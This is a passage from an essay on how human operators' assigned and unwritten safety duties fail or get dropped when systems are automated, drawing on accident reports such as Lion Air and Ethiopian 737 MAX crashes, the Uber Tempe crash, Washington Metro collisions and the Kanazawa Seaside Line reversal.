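| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several movements before noticing the pattern; set the switches, put them back, and set them again when the problem returned | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed; 189 people died |
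| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Partly countered the first movement; set the switches after the second, with the nose still trimmed down; later apparently switched the electric trim back on | Crashed; 157 people died |

The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the crew that landed. This was probably partly because the fault did not look much like a runaway. The stabiliser moved for nine or ten seconds at a time, and stopped sooner if a pilot trimmed against it. A crew already dealing with unreliable speeds and a stall warning could take each movement as one more thing to correct.

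The Ethiopian crew used the right switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They had better instructions than the Lion Air crews because the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual in November 2018. The revised manual described the signs of a false sensor reading and included an instruction to leave the switches at cut-out for the rest of the flight. The change did not reduce the number of warnings in the cockpit.

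The design depended on nearly every crew succeeding, even if the procedure was sound and a well-trained crew should have managed it on an individual flight, as one crew eventually did. For a failure that would otherwise be catastrophic, a rating of "major" is safe only if crews fail no more than about once in 10,000 times. At that rate, the chance of losing two or more aircraft in three such flights would be about 3 in 100 million. Three flights are too few to estimate the true failure rate, but they are enough to reject a rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

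Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said investigators had found a gap between the assumptions about pilots and what crews experienced when they faced several alarms at once. The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to require manufacturers of all large passenger aircraft, not only the 737 MAX, to consider every alert that a fault might set off. Another was to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found such methods lacking in 2002. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, with an MCAS that compared both sensors and acted only once each time the angle became too steep. Pilots also received new training, but the new design relied much less on them to correct its failures.

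Some duties come with no reminder at the moment they must be carried out. RAIB's *Overspeeds in blanket speed restrictions, south Wales, 27 January 2025* (2025) describes eight trains that broke a 50 mph limit imposed because of high winds, five of them at around 90 mph. Such limits have no trackside signs, so drivers were supposed to remember them from a notice where they came on duty, in some cases many hours earlier. Three drivers called a signaller to ask whether the limit applied, and each was told that it did not, because the email announcing it had gone unread in a shared inbox. The radio system could have played an automatic reminder as each train approached, but the signallers said they rarely used this feature, although Network Rail's procedures required it.

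### Capacity: the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven

When a process plant counts an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard, the analysts usually picture one alarm and one operator who is free to deal with it. Conditions at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, were very different on 24 July 1994.

A lightning strike started a fire that morning and upset several of the refinery's units. As the operators tried to restore one of them, the catalytic cracker, a vessel's outlet valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could leave only through the relief system, which was built to carry gas to the flare. About five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant, a pipe in the flare system broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

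In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If reading each alarm and deciding what to do about it took only ten seconds, two people splitting the work evenly would have needed 23 minutes, without any time to work out why the vessel was filling up.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control panel graphics also gave no overview of the process. Each alarm drew attention to one reading on one piece of equipment, but an overview might have shown the operators that far more liquid was entering the unit than leaving it.

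Alarms were only part of the cause of the accident. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. But several of these failings made more work for the operators. The false valve reading, for example, gave them a problem to solve when they had the least time for it.

A layer of protection analysis can miss conflicts between an operator's duties even when every entry is correct, because its worksheets treat one accident scenario at a time. A plant may have thirty alarms, each with its own sensor, a written response and ten minutes to carry it out, and each may deserve credit for a tenfold risk reduction. But one lightning strike can set off all thirty, leaving an operator who could have handled any one of them with thirty responses to carry out in the same ten minutes.

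The alarm guide EEMUA 191, first published five years after the explosion, suggests that an operator can comfortably handle about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and can probably manage up to ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The two operators at Milford Haven had about 250 in that time. Companies can cut the number by removing alarms that call for no action and suppressing the dozens that sound only because a unit has stopped. The work is slow because somebody who knows the process has to justify each of thousands of alarms.

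### Sustained attention: the Uber test car in Tempe

An assigned duty can also fail because the operator has too little to do. In 2018 Uber was testing automated cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. The software did all the driving. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

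At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
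| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarded her earlier movements at each switch, and did not predict a collision |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and began a one-second delay, with no braking and no alert |
| 0.2 | The delay ended; an alert sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

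Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the operator was the main protection. Afterward, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

The car, a Volvo, had factory-installed emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on and with ideal sensors. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

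All the other conditions held reasonably well. The operator could see the road directly, without relying on the software. In a police test at the same place and time of night, an officer in the car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, a distance a car covers in nearly ten seconds at 45 mph. The officer was driving slowly and looking for a pedestrian, so a normal driver would have had less warning, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator also had little else to do, and was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

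The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. The operator had driven this route 73 times in automatic mode. People are poor at this kind of watching. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump, and they missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Uber let its operators drive for up to four and a half hours before a required break. The crash came 39 minutes into the trip on public roads.

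Uber's written rules banned phones at the wheel, and the company could fire operators for breaking the ban. Cameras filmed the inside of each car, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which the NTSB criticised because it gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving.

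### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where public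 accounts focused on errors by the operators or pilots.

The Tempe crash only partly fits this idea. The operator broke a clear rule, and watching the road would probably have saved a life, so it is hard to say the operator lacked control. But Uber, not the operator, chose the silent one-second delay and the single operator per car, and accepted the loss of Volvo's braking. A fair account has to include both the operator's failure and Uber's decisions, as the NTSB's does.

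The Cambrian signallers come closer to what Elish describes, although nobody blamed them. If the fourth train had killed someone at the level crossing, the obvious fact would have been that a signaller had confirmed seven restrictions that were not there. Staff had deleted or overwritten much of the relevant data while restoring the service, so to find the fault, RAIB needed Hitachi to build a laboratory replica of the system and work out its behaviour from the program itself. A less thorough inquiry could easily have looked no further than the signaller's confirmation. The company would then have retrained or replaced the signaller and left the screen unchanged.

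### When procedures do work

Defenders of procedures can fairly reply that these duties were badly designed, and that people reliably perform well-designed ones every day. The changes on the Cambrian line support this view. After the incident, Network Rail had staff enter every restriction by hand after a restart, and sent a test train to confirm the restrictions before normal running resumed. It later replaced this procedure with a second, deliberate restart, during which staff check that the restrictions have loaded. They then verify the result on a data logger that records messages between the computers. Maintenance staff also check every day that the restrictions are reaching trains.

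A person still compares a list with a display, but now all four conditions hold. The logger does not get its data from the part of GEST that failed, so it would have shown the missing upload in 2017. The restart is an unmistakable cue, and the check has no deadline because trains must wait for permission to move. Signallers have less to do while the trains wait, and the check needs only a few minutes of concentration about once a month.

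Even attention can be improved for a check this short. Japanese railway staff point at a signal or gauge and say aloud what it shows. In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, people doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions without this technique and 0.38 with it. A laboratory task leaves out most of what distracts people at work, so the benefit on a real railway may well be smaller. The technique also requires something to point at, so it suits a driver who checks the doors at every station but is of little use to somebody watching an empty road for hours.

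Good procedures also take a lot of work to keep up. The Cambrian checks required an extra restart each time and gave maintenance staff a daily task, and RAIB still wanted a technical solution so that safety would no longer depend on the checks. In Tempe, the operator's attention lapsed, and Uber responded by putting a second person in each car. That is practical for a test programme, but not for a taxi service meant to run without a driver.

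## Safety duties that nobody wrote down

A metro driver sees a hole in the lineside fence and reports it by radio. A gas platform technician walking to read a gauge hears a hiss and goes to look. No safety calculation relies on these actions, and there may be no instructions to take them, so an engineer could read every document about either job without finding any mention of them.

### What counts as a tacit duty

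A tacit duty is one that people perform regularly although no document requires it. "Regularly" means that people in the job normally do it when the occasion arises, even if that is once in several years. Few train drivers ever see a hole in the railway fence, but the railway still benefits if nine out of ten would report one. A document "requires" a task only if a newcomer could learn from it what to do and a supervisor could use it to check whether the task was done, so an instruction to drive safely is too vague to count.

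A duty is assigned if a document assigns it, whether or not the person remembers the document. A driver on the Elizabeth line who looks at the platform cameras out of habit, without thinking of the rule book, is still performing an assigned duty. Skill is separate, because it concerns how well someone performs a task. A driver who stops smoothly on wet rails is more skilful than one who slides past the end of the platform, but both have the same assigned duty to stop at the platform.

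Heroism is too rare to count as a duty. At Ealing Broadway another passenger helped to free the person whom the train was dragging, but no railway could plan on that happening again. Some rescues look heroic and are really the result of routine. Railway Technology's *London Underground* quotes Mick Whelan, leader of the train drivers' union ASLEF, on a driver who saw a child's hand reaching up from the track when all the automatic devices showed the platform as clear. The driver was making the final visual check before departure, which is an ordinary part of the job. (London Underground replied that a driverless network would have a different design, so the case says little about driverless trains.)

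Workarounds are harder to separate from tacit duties, because the person using one often means to make things safer. On the Washington Metro, trains were supposed to run automatically in the rush hour. One train operator kept switching to manual control at stations because they didn't trust the automatic system to line the train up with the platform before the doors opened. Managers took the operator off duty for this three times in August 2008. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the same operator was driving manually on 22 June 2009, at about 25 mph where the system allowed 45. The train was going so slowly that it stopped entirely inside a stretch of track where the signalling could not detect it, and another train ran into it. Congestion could have slowed an automatic train just as much, so the workaround was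 only part of the bad luck. After the accident the Metro made the workaround an assigned duty by putting every train under manual control and having them all stop at the platform marker that this operator had preferred.

A workaround replaces the prescribed way of doing something, while a tacit duty adds something that the prescribed way leaves out. Both are part of what safety researchers call "work as done", the job as people actually do it, rather than "work as imagined", the job as procedures describe it. Erik Hollnagel, who helped to popularise the terms, argues that people always have to adjust their work because nobody can write procedures for every condition. Trade unions have long exploited this with the work-to-rule, in which staff follow every instruction exactly and the service slows down. But work as done also includes neglect, such as watching a television show in a test car.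 When practice differs from procedure, somebody therefore still has to work out whether the difference makes the system safer.

### The Helsinki metro drivers

Karvonen, Aaltonen and colleagues (2011), in *Hidden roles of the train driver*, looked for such differences on the Helsinki metro while it still had drivers. The city planned to automate the metro by the end of 2014, with a computer driving each train and staff monitoring the traffic from a control room, and the researchers investigated what would be lost along with the drivers. The loss seemed small at first, because the line was about 15 km long, with one fork, and driving a train along it was not difficult. Karvonen (2019) reprints the study in the dissertation *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems* and describes one of the study's aims as finding things that the automation project might have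 overlooked.

The team used core-task analysis, a method for working out what a job has to achieve, in three linked studies. They first interviewed 12 drivers and traffic controllers. They then rode in the cab with four drivers, staying silent for the first run over the whole route and afterwards asking about what they had seen. Finally, they held a workshop with the participants, using photographs and video of the work to discuss episodes they had not understood. Pictures help because experienced people can find it hard to list what they notice. When the researchers showed a photograph of a station taken from an arriving train, the participants could immediately point out several things a driver would take into account.

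The hidden functions that they found fall into a few groups:

- Anticipating. Drivers looked out for people who might need more time or care at a platform, such as children, drunk passengers and people with poor sight. They could also spot small faults and holes in fences before these led to something worse.
- Observing and interpreting. Having seen the same arrival many times, drivers could tell at once when something on a platform was out of the ordinary. They watched the roads beside the open-air track, and one driver had made an emergency stop when a truck fell from a bridge onto the line.
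- Linking other staff. Drivers gave the control room first-hand news of trains, tracks and platforms, and worked with guards and maintenance staff. When they changed shifts, about every two hours, they told each other about current faults and traffic.

Some of the situations that called for these functions were fairly common. From 2006 to 2010 the metro's log recorded 205 cases of unauthorised people on the tracks and 269 technical faults with train doors. Minor incidents are probably missing from the log, since a driver who persuades a passenger to let go of a door has little reason to report it. The designers of the automated metro did not expect a system for detecting intruders to work in Finnish weather, so they did not include one in the plan. A train would have kept going towards a person or object on the line.

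Karvonen and colleagues warned that automation could harm safety and service quality if the new system did not account for these roles. The warning is reasonable, but the study does not measure how much safety would be lost. The transport company chose the participants, only four drivers took part in the observations, and people whose occupation is about to disappear may exaggerate its importance. The researchers acknowledge these limits and add that accidents are too rare to show whether an automated metro is safer than a conventional one.

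"Hidden" is also a broader term than "tacit". Some functions, such as escorting passengers out of a tunnel or answering emergency calls, are very likely in the drivers' instructions. Watching the traffic on a nearby road, or telling the next driver about a door that sticks, is more likely to be tacit. Anyone using the study to plan a driverless metro would still have to check each finding against the rule book.

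The warning was never tested in Helsinki, because the city's transport company ended its automation contract with the supplier, Siemens, in early 2015 after years of delay and disputes. When the western extension opened in November 2017, its trains had drivers. The hidden roles were not the reason the project ended.

### Perceiving, recognising and acting

To perform a tacit duty, a person has to notice a sign, recognise what it means, and have the tools and authority to act on it. A Helsinki driver arriving at a station could see clearly through the front window, remembered many earlier arrivals, and had the horn, loudspeaker and brake within reach.

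Someone else who takes over a driver's safety duties may lack the knowledge or the position to carry them out. The newer Helsinki trains gave many false alarms in normal running, which drivers recognised because they occurred at the same places on the line. On a driverless train, the alarms would go straight to the traffic controllers, who might not know enough about the conditions around that train to tell a false alarm from a real one. An attendant halfway along the train would understand the danger of a person on the track, but would probably see them too late to stop.

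Authority matters most when someone notices a problem they cannot fix alone. A driver who sees a damaged fence needs a radio and someone at the other end who will send a repair crew. When the drivers in south Wales queried the wind speed limit, a signaller gave them the wrong answer and the query went no further.

Training can teach operators much of what they need to recognize when to perform an assigned duty, such as shutting off the feed when a particular alarm sounds. For a tacit duty, they usually learn this from experience or from colleagues, so new recruits may miss the sign even with the same view and controls as everyone else. Experience can also lead people to the wrong conclusion, as it probably did on the Washington Metro.

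### Rosslyn and Fort Totten

The Washington Metro detects trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through the rails of each section of track. A train's wheels divert the signal, which shows that the section is occupied. The control system then sends each train a speed that keeps it clear of the train in front. If a circuit fails to detect a train, the system may treat that section as empty.

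This happened on 7 June 2005 in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn. Trains had backed up during the evening rush, and one was standing in a 900-foot circuit that did not detect it. The train behind was running automatically and kept receiving commands to proceed. Its operator saw the standing train, realised their own train was not slowing, and pressed the stop button. The train stopped about 50 feet short, by the operator's estimate. When the queue moved up, this second train moved into the same circuit and also went undetected. The operator of a third train used the emergency brake and stopped an estimated 20 feet behind it.

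Rosslyn is a borderline case of a tacit duty, because a broad instruction to watch the track covered a specific protection that the Metro's collision analysis had not considered. In automatic mode, operators were responsible for monitoring the console and the condition of the track, so looking ahead was an assigned duty. A duty to take over when the system stopped detecting a train is harder to find in any document. A consultancy analysed the possible causes of a collision for the Metro in 1980, but the NTSB reports that the analysis did not cover failures in the components of the train control system. It therefore could not have credited operators with catching such failures.

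The Metro nearly missed the significance of what the operators had done. The first operator reported a problem with speed commands. About an hour and a half later, an engineer discussing a different fault overheard somebody mention the emergency braking and asked for the data. Engineers then found that the circuit had failed and immediately restricted the section to one train at a time. They replaced all the circuit's components, wrote software to search for similar failures, and began testing circuits in the middle as well as at the end. Records examined later showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains from time to time since at least October 1988, when the available data began.

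Four years later, a circuit near Fort Totten station also failed. From 17 June 2009, when a crew replaced one of its parts, it missed almost every train that passed. Each train lost its speed commands there, so the operator's display dropped to 0 mph and the train began to slow, but it normally coasted into the next circuit and carried on. On the usual timetable, more than a thousand trains would have passed in the five days before the accident. The NTSB found no record that any operator had reported the loss of speed commands. Operators could see the display drop, but a brief command to slow down is unremarkable on a busy line.

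On the afternoon of 22 June, the slow, manually driven train stopped inside the faulty circuit, where the system could not detect it. The automatic train behind it had also stopped, but after about 17 seconds the system sent it a command of 55 mph. It accelerated and hit the first train at about 49 mph, killing nine people, including the operator of the second train.

That operator had applied the emergency brake, but the NTSB concluded that there was not enough time to stop once the standing train had come into full view. In tests on the same curve, investigators could see the whole train only from 470 feet away. A train that began braking at that point would still have hit the standing train at about 24 mph, or at 44 mph if the operator had braked three seconds later.

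Part of the standing train was visible from 1,180 feet. If the second train was doing 50 to 55 mph and braked steadily, it could have stopped in roughly 600 feet, so an operator who knew at first glimpse that the automatic system had failed would have had enough distance. At 55 mph, the operator would have had about seven seconds to realize the system had failed. But a partial view of a train around a curve doesn't show that it is standing still, and operators saw trains ahead of them every day.

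The operator's experience would also have suggested that all was well. According to a passenger, the operator had announced that they were waiting for a train ahead, although it was not visible from where they had stopped. The NTSB thinks the operator may have assumed it was there. When the train started again, the operator would naturally have concluded that the train ahead had moved on. The operators at Rosslyn, who were the last protection against a collision, had realised in time that their trains were not slowing for an obstacle, but with only 50 and 20 feet to spare.

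Two operators exposed a weakness at Rosslyn by braking, and the lasting benefit should have been the new test, which did not depend on anyone's eyesight. But the Metro failed to make sure that staff used the test throughout the system. The NTSB includes this failure in the probable cause of the Fort Totten collision and says the test would have identified the faulty circuit before the accident.

### Gas leaks that the detectors missed

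Rail accidents of this kind are too rare for statistics. Gas leaks on offshore oil and gas installations are more common, and companies in British waters report them to HSE. Hilditch and McNay, in *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, analysed HSE's data for October 1992 to December 2015 and counted how many leaks the fixed gas detectors had caught:

| Severity of leak | Leaks reported | Caught by fixed detectors | Not caught by them |
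|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 152 | 97 (64%) | 55 |
| Significant | 1,409 | 770 (55%) | 639 |
| Minor | 1,058 | 482 (46%) | 576 |
| All | 2,619 | 1,349 (52%) | 1,270 |

The 1,270 leaks in the last column are in the database, so somebody must have learned of them in another way. Companies have to report on HSE's form which detectors went off and whether people saw, heard or smelled signs of the leak (Bruce, 1995). People probably found many of these leaks, but 1,270 is an upper limit because a portable detector or a falling pressure reading would account for some of them. The data may also understate what people contribute, because a technician may well have smelled a leak that also set off a detector.

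Fixed detectors can miss a leak when the wind disperses the gas before it reaches them in sufficient concentration. This explains the low detection rate better than the common industry view that small leaks, which fixed detectors are not meant to catch, distort the figures. Hilditch and McNay show that excluding minor leaks raises the rate only to 55.5%. HSE's *Acoustic leak detection* makes the same point about dispersal in well-ventilated areas, although it gives conventional detectors a higher success rate of 65%. A person walking past can hear a leak even when the wind is carrying the gas away from every detector.

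Most companies presumably tell their staff to report any leak they find, so reporting is an assigned duty. Being in a position to find a leak is the tacit part. A technician whose work order covers only reading a gauge may pass dozens of joints and valves on the way, listening without particularly meaning to.

### Laws that require what nobody has listed

Some laws cover unwritten duties by requiring them in general terms. Under Rule 2 of the 1972 international collision regulations for ships, following the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. For example, the regulations have no specific rule requiring a moving ship to keep clear of one at anchor, but courts treat this as ordinary practice. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act similarly requires all employees to take reasonable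 care of other people affected by their work.

Such clauses are useful because rule-writers cannot foresee everything. A sailor cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that no rule mentioned the danger, and the clause also gives the sailor some authority to act. But it leaves the duties themselves unwritten, so someone designing a crewless ship must first find out what seamen ordinarily do before turning "the ordinary practice of seamen" into a specification.

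People can also dispute what a general clause covers. A Washington Metro rule gave train operators the "ultimate and final responsibility" for their passengers' safety. The operator who insisted on manual control cited it as permission. The NTSB disagreed, because such rules are meant for unusual circumstances in which following a procedure would create a risk. Since the clause assigned a responsibility without specifying a task, both the operator and the managers could claim to be following the rules.

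### Tacit duties in hindsight

After almost any accident, people can think of someone who might have noticed something and say that person had a tacit duty to notice it. If the term covers everything that would have helped, it is useless for design and unfair to the people concerned. Stories of successful rescues make this problem worse, because people rarely tell the story of a driver who passed the same sign and saw nothing. On the Cambrian line, three drivers passed before the fourth reported a fault.

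The word "regularly" guards against this. Anyone who claims that a tacit duty exists should be able to name the hazard, the sign and the action, and show that several people in the job act on that sign. The best evidence comes from watching or questioning them before anything has gone wrong. Whoever makes the claim also has to check that no document already requires the task.

Fort Totten shows that the definition can exclude an action that looks like a safety duty in hindsight. A single report of the lost speed commands might have led engineers to the faulty circuit. But there were more than a thousand trains and no recorded report, so operators probably didn't report such losses regularly. Reporting them would have been a good duty to assign, but it was not already a tacit one. Braking for a standing train fits the definition much better, since all three operators who found one ahead of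 them braked, although one braked too late.

The Helsinki findings are stronger evidence in this respect, because the researchers collected them before automation and were not trying to explain an accident. Several participants could assess a platform at a glance, which suggests that they did so regularly. But the emergency stop for the falling truck was one driver's response to one event, so it does not show by itself that drivers regularly watch the bridges.

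This standard will miss some real duties, because they may arise too rarely for a researcher to see them performed. The best substitute is to describe the situation to experienced people separately and compare what they say they would do. England's Admiralty Court does something similar when it hears collision cases with nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise the judge on what good seamanship required. People's accounts of what they would do are weaker evidence than observation, because people do not always act as they expect to, but an engineer can collect these accounts before the ship sails.

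## What happens to a duty when the operator is removed

When automation takes over a job, one of five things can happen to each of the operator's duties. The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama has examples of most of them. It is a rubber-tyred railway about 11 km long whose trains have run without staff on board since 1994. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) describes how the line works as part of its investigation of a 2019 train crash there.

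- The machine performs the duty. Equipment on each train compares the speed with the limit and brakes if the train is going too fast, as a driver watching a speedometer would.
- A design change makes the duty unnecessary. Every platform has gates that open only when a train has stopped in the right place, so nobody has to watch for passengers stepping off the edge in front of a train. Full-height platform screen doors do this more thoroughly, because people cannot climb over them.
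- Another person takes the duty over. Two dispatchers in a control room watch every train and platform on monitors, and can stop a train in an emergency.
- Someone knowingly gives the duty up. The Seaside Line report has no example of this, but the designers of Helsinki's driverless metro came close when they left intruder detection out of the plan. A company can defend such a choice if it records the extra risk and somebody with the authority to do so accepts it.
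- Nobody and nothing performs the duty, although its hazard remains and no one decided to give it up. This is a dropped duty.

A replacement may also cover only part of a duty. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska (2022) point out in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* that a driver can hear a rail break, or feel that the train has taken a set of points much too fast. One substitute they suggest is a maintenance train that examines the rails with ultrasound. It would find cracks that no driver could hear, but if a rail broke an hour after an inspection, the maintenance train would not detect the break until the next one. A driver who heard the break could warn the following train by radio.

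To show that a duty has been dropped, one has to establish four things:

1. People used to perform it.
2. The hazard remains.
3. Nobody and nothing performs it now.
4. No one decided to give it up.

The first condition excludes actions that would have helped but people never regularly took. The second excludes duties that a design change has made unnecessary, such as watching a platform edge that now has screen doors. The third excludes duties that a machine performs imperfectly. For example, if a camera misses one trespasser in a hundred, somebody is already responsible for improving it.

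The fourth is the hardest to establish, because a missing record does not prove that nobody made a decision. The best evidence is often what the designers remember, but investigators usually ask them after an accident, when they may be more comfortable saying they never thought of the loss than that they accepted it.

### Why nobody notices

Engineers test a new system against its requirements. If a train is required to stop at a red signal, one that runs past the signal fails the test. A tacit duty has no requirement, so engineers don't test for it. An assigned duty is somewhat less likely to be lost, but if it appears only in the drivers' rule book, a project that abolishes drivers may set it aside with the rest of the book.

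Trials can reveal a gap that nobody has written a test for, but only if the hazard occurs during the trial. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until one dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. An investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator describes this as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. At one injury per five million miles, a trial of a million miles would have an 82% chance of producing none. The company would need about 15 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one. The true rate may have been higher, since the US road safety regulator counted three pedestrian injuries in the reports it analysed (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). But draggings are rarer than injuries, because the person also has to end up under a car that then moves.

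Many trials also keep a person on board, who may go on performing the duty without anyone noticing. The Seaside Line ran its trains automatically with a crew on board for two years before removing them. If a crew member on such a trial brakes for something the equipment missed, the record shows a safe stop. Somebody has to ask why the train stopped, and on the Washington Metro in 2005 that happened only because an engineer overheard a conversation.

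### What an automated car inherits from its driver

Carmakers set lower requirements for some parts because they expect drivers to cope when those parts fail. Many of these duties can disappear at once if another company fits an autonomy kit, a set of sensors, computers and motors that drives an existing model of car. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) argues that the kit must do everything that the carmaker's analysis assumed a driver would do. If it cannot, the car's original safety case no longer holds, even if no part of the car itself has changed.

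Their examples of what drivers do include:

- pressing hard on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails
- keeping control after a tyre bursts
- pumping the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system gives up on a slippery road
- steering by starlight to a stop after the headlights fail at speed
- dealing with an engine that delivers power nobody asked for

When brake assistance fails, a driver feels that the pedal is stiff and the car is hardly slowing, and pushes harder. To do the same, an automated driving kit has to measure how quickly the car is slowing, distinguish weak brakes from an icy road, and have a motor strong enough to push the pedal without assistance. If an engineer chose the motor by measuring the force needed when the assistance is working, the kit would meet its own specification but the car would lose this protection.

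The makers of the kit may have no practical way to learn about such assumptions, because the analysis belongs to the carmaker. Koopman, Kane and Black want them to obtain or reconstruct the assumptions and, where that is impossible, recommend using two methods together. One is to consider what the kit would do if each vehicle component failed, although analysts may struggle to judge whether the vehicle can handle the worst failures by itself. The other is to assume that every defect reported in comparable cars will happen again. These defects have included long braking delays and a drivetrain that reported the opposite of the car's actual direction.

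The problem is smaller for a carmaker that develops its own driving software, since it can look up its own ratings. It is also smaller for faults rated as hard to control, because the analysts assumed the driver could do little about them. Even a complete set of ratings would leave gaps, however. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, so a burst tyre or a shattered windscreen (another of the paper's examples) would not normally appear in the analysis. Drivers deal with these too, and the makers of a kit would have to find that out some other way.

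Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that engineers often rely on a person to keep a system within the setting that its safety case covers. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid flying in extreme weather. Without a person, the vehicle has to detect that it is leaving the conditions it was designed for and respond safely. Koopman and Widen list robotaxis that dragged fallen power lines down a street and one that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete, which human drivers are expected to avoid even though there is probably no written rule about it.

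### The train that ran the wrong way

At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a driverless train with 25 passengers set off backwards from Shin-Sugita, a terminus of the Seaside Line. It ran 24.5 metres and hit the buffers at about 25 km/h, although they were designed for only 10 km/h. The collision injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

About an hour earlier, a wire had broken in the first car. It carried the "outbound" signal to the motors, and had probably been touching a steel edge since the manufacturer built the train, so that vibration gradually wore through its insulation. A second wire carried the "inbound" signal. When neither wire was live, the motor controllers used the last direction in their memory. This is why the fault stayed hidden for two trips:

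| Departure | Direction ordered | Signal reaching the motors | Direction the train took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15, wire breaks on the way | Outbound | None after the break | Outbound, from memory |
| 19:43 | Inbound | Inbound | Inbound |
| 20:15 | Outbound | None | Inbound, from memory |

Three protections could have prevented the collision, but each had a gap. Equipment at the station checked the train's direction before departure, but the signal it received came from a different wire, which indicated the leading cab, so the result was "outbound". An onboard function compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction signal to detect backward movement, but it did nothing if there was no signal. The overrun protection relied on an antenna in the car furthest from the buffers, and the antenna reached the protected stretch of track only after the train had hit the buffers and pushed them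 back another 86 mm.

The wheel sensors could detect the reversal, because they measured which way the wheels were turning. The emergency brake also worked, and came on when the impact briefly opened a door. The system lacked the recognition step between them, because its logic had no rule that a train moving without a direction signal should stop.

A driver in the leading cab would have seen the platform moving the wrong way almost at once. The train took about eight seconds to reach the buffers. If the brakes could slow it as quickly as the motors had sped it up, a driver who braked within four seconds would have stopped it in about 16 metres.

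How well does this fit the four-part test?

Until 1994, crews were there to perform the duty. The Japan Transport Safety Board expects the crew of a staffed train to notice it running backwards and make an emergency stop, but gives no instance of a crew on this line having done so. When a train ran backwards in 2019, nothing performed this duty. The railway company, the vehicle manufacturer and the equipment makers all said they had never imagined such an event, which suggests that nobody decided to drop the duty. They had held 32 design review meetings and 31 further meetings on the design, and had discussed broken wires in some of the other circuits. The manufacturer's own review included an item on safety and the environment, with the result "no finding".

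There is a good case that this was an ordinary design fault. The line's older trains could not have reversed in this way, because their motors would not run without a direction signal. Ordinary trains with drivers also normally send power to the motors only if a direction signal is present. The new trains combined a motor controller intended for ordinary trains with a circuit based on the line's older ones, and lost the protection that each design had on its own. On this view, the lost protection was a condition in a circuit and had nothing to do with a driver. Six other Japanese companies with driverless trains compared several sources of information about direction and kept the train still if the sources disagreed. The vehicle manufacturer also believed that the backward-movement detector would cover a train that went the wrong way, so the duty seems to have been given to a machine that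 could not fully perform it rather than forgotten.

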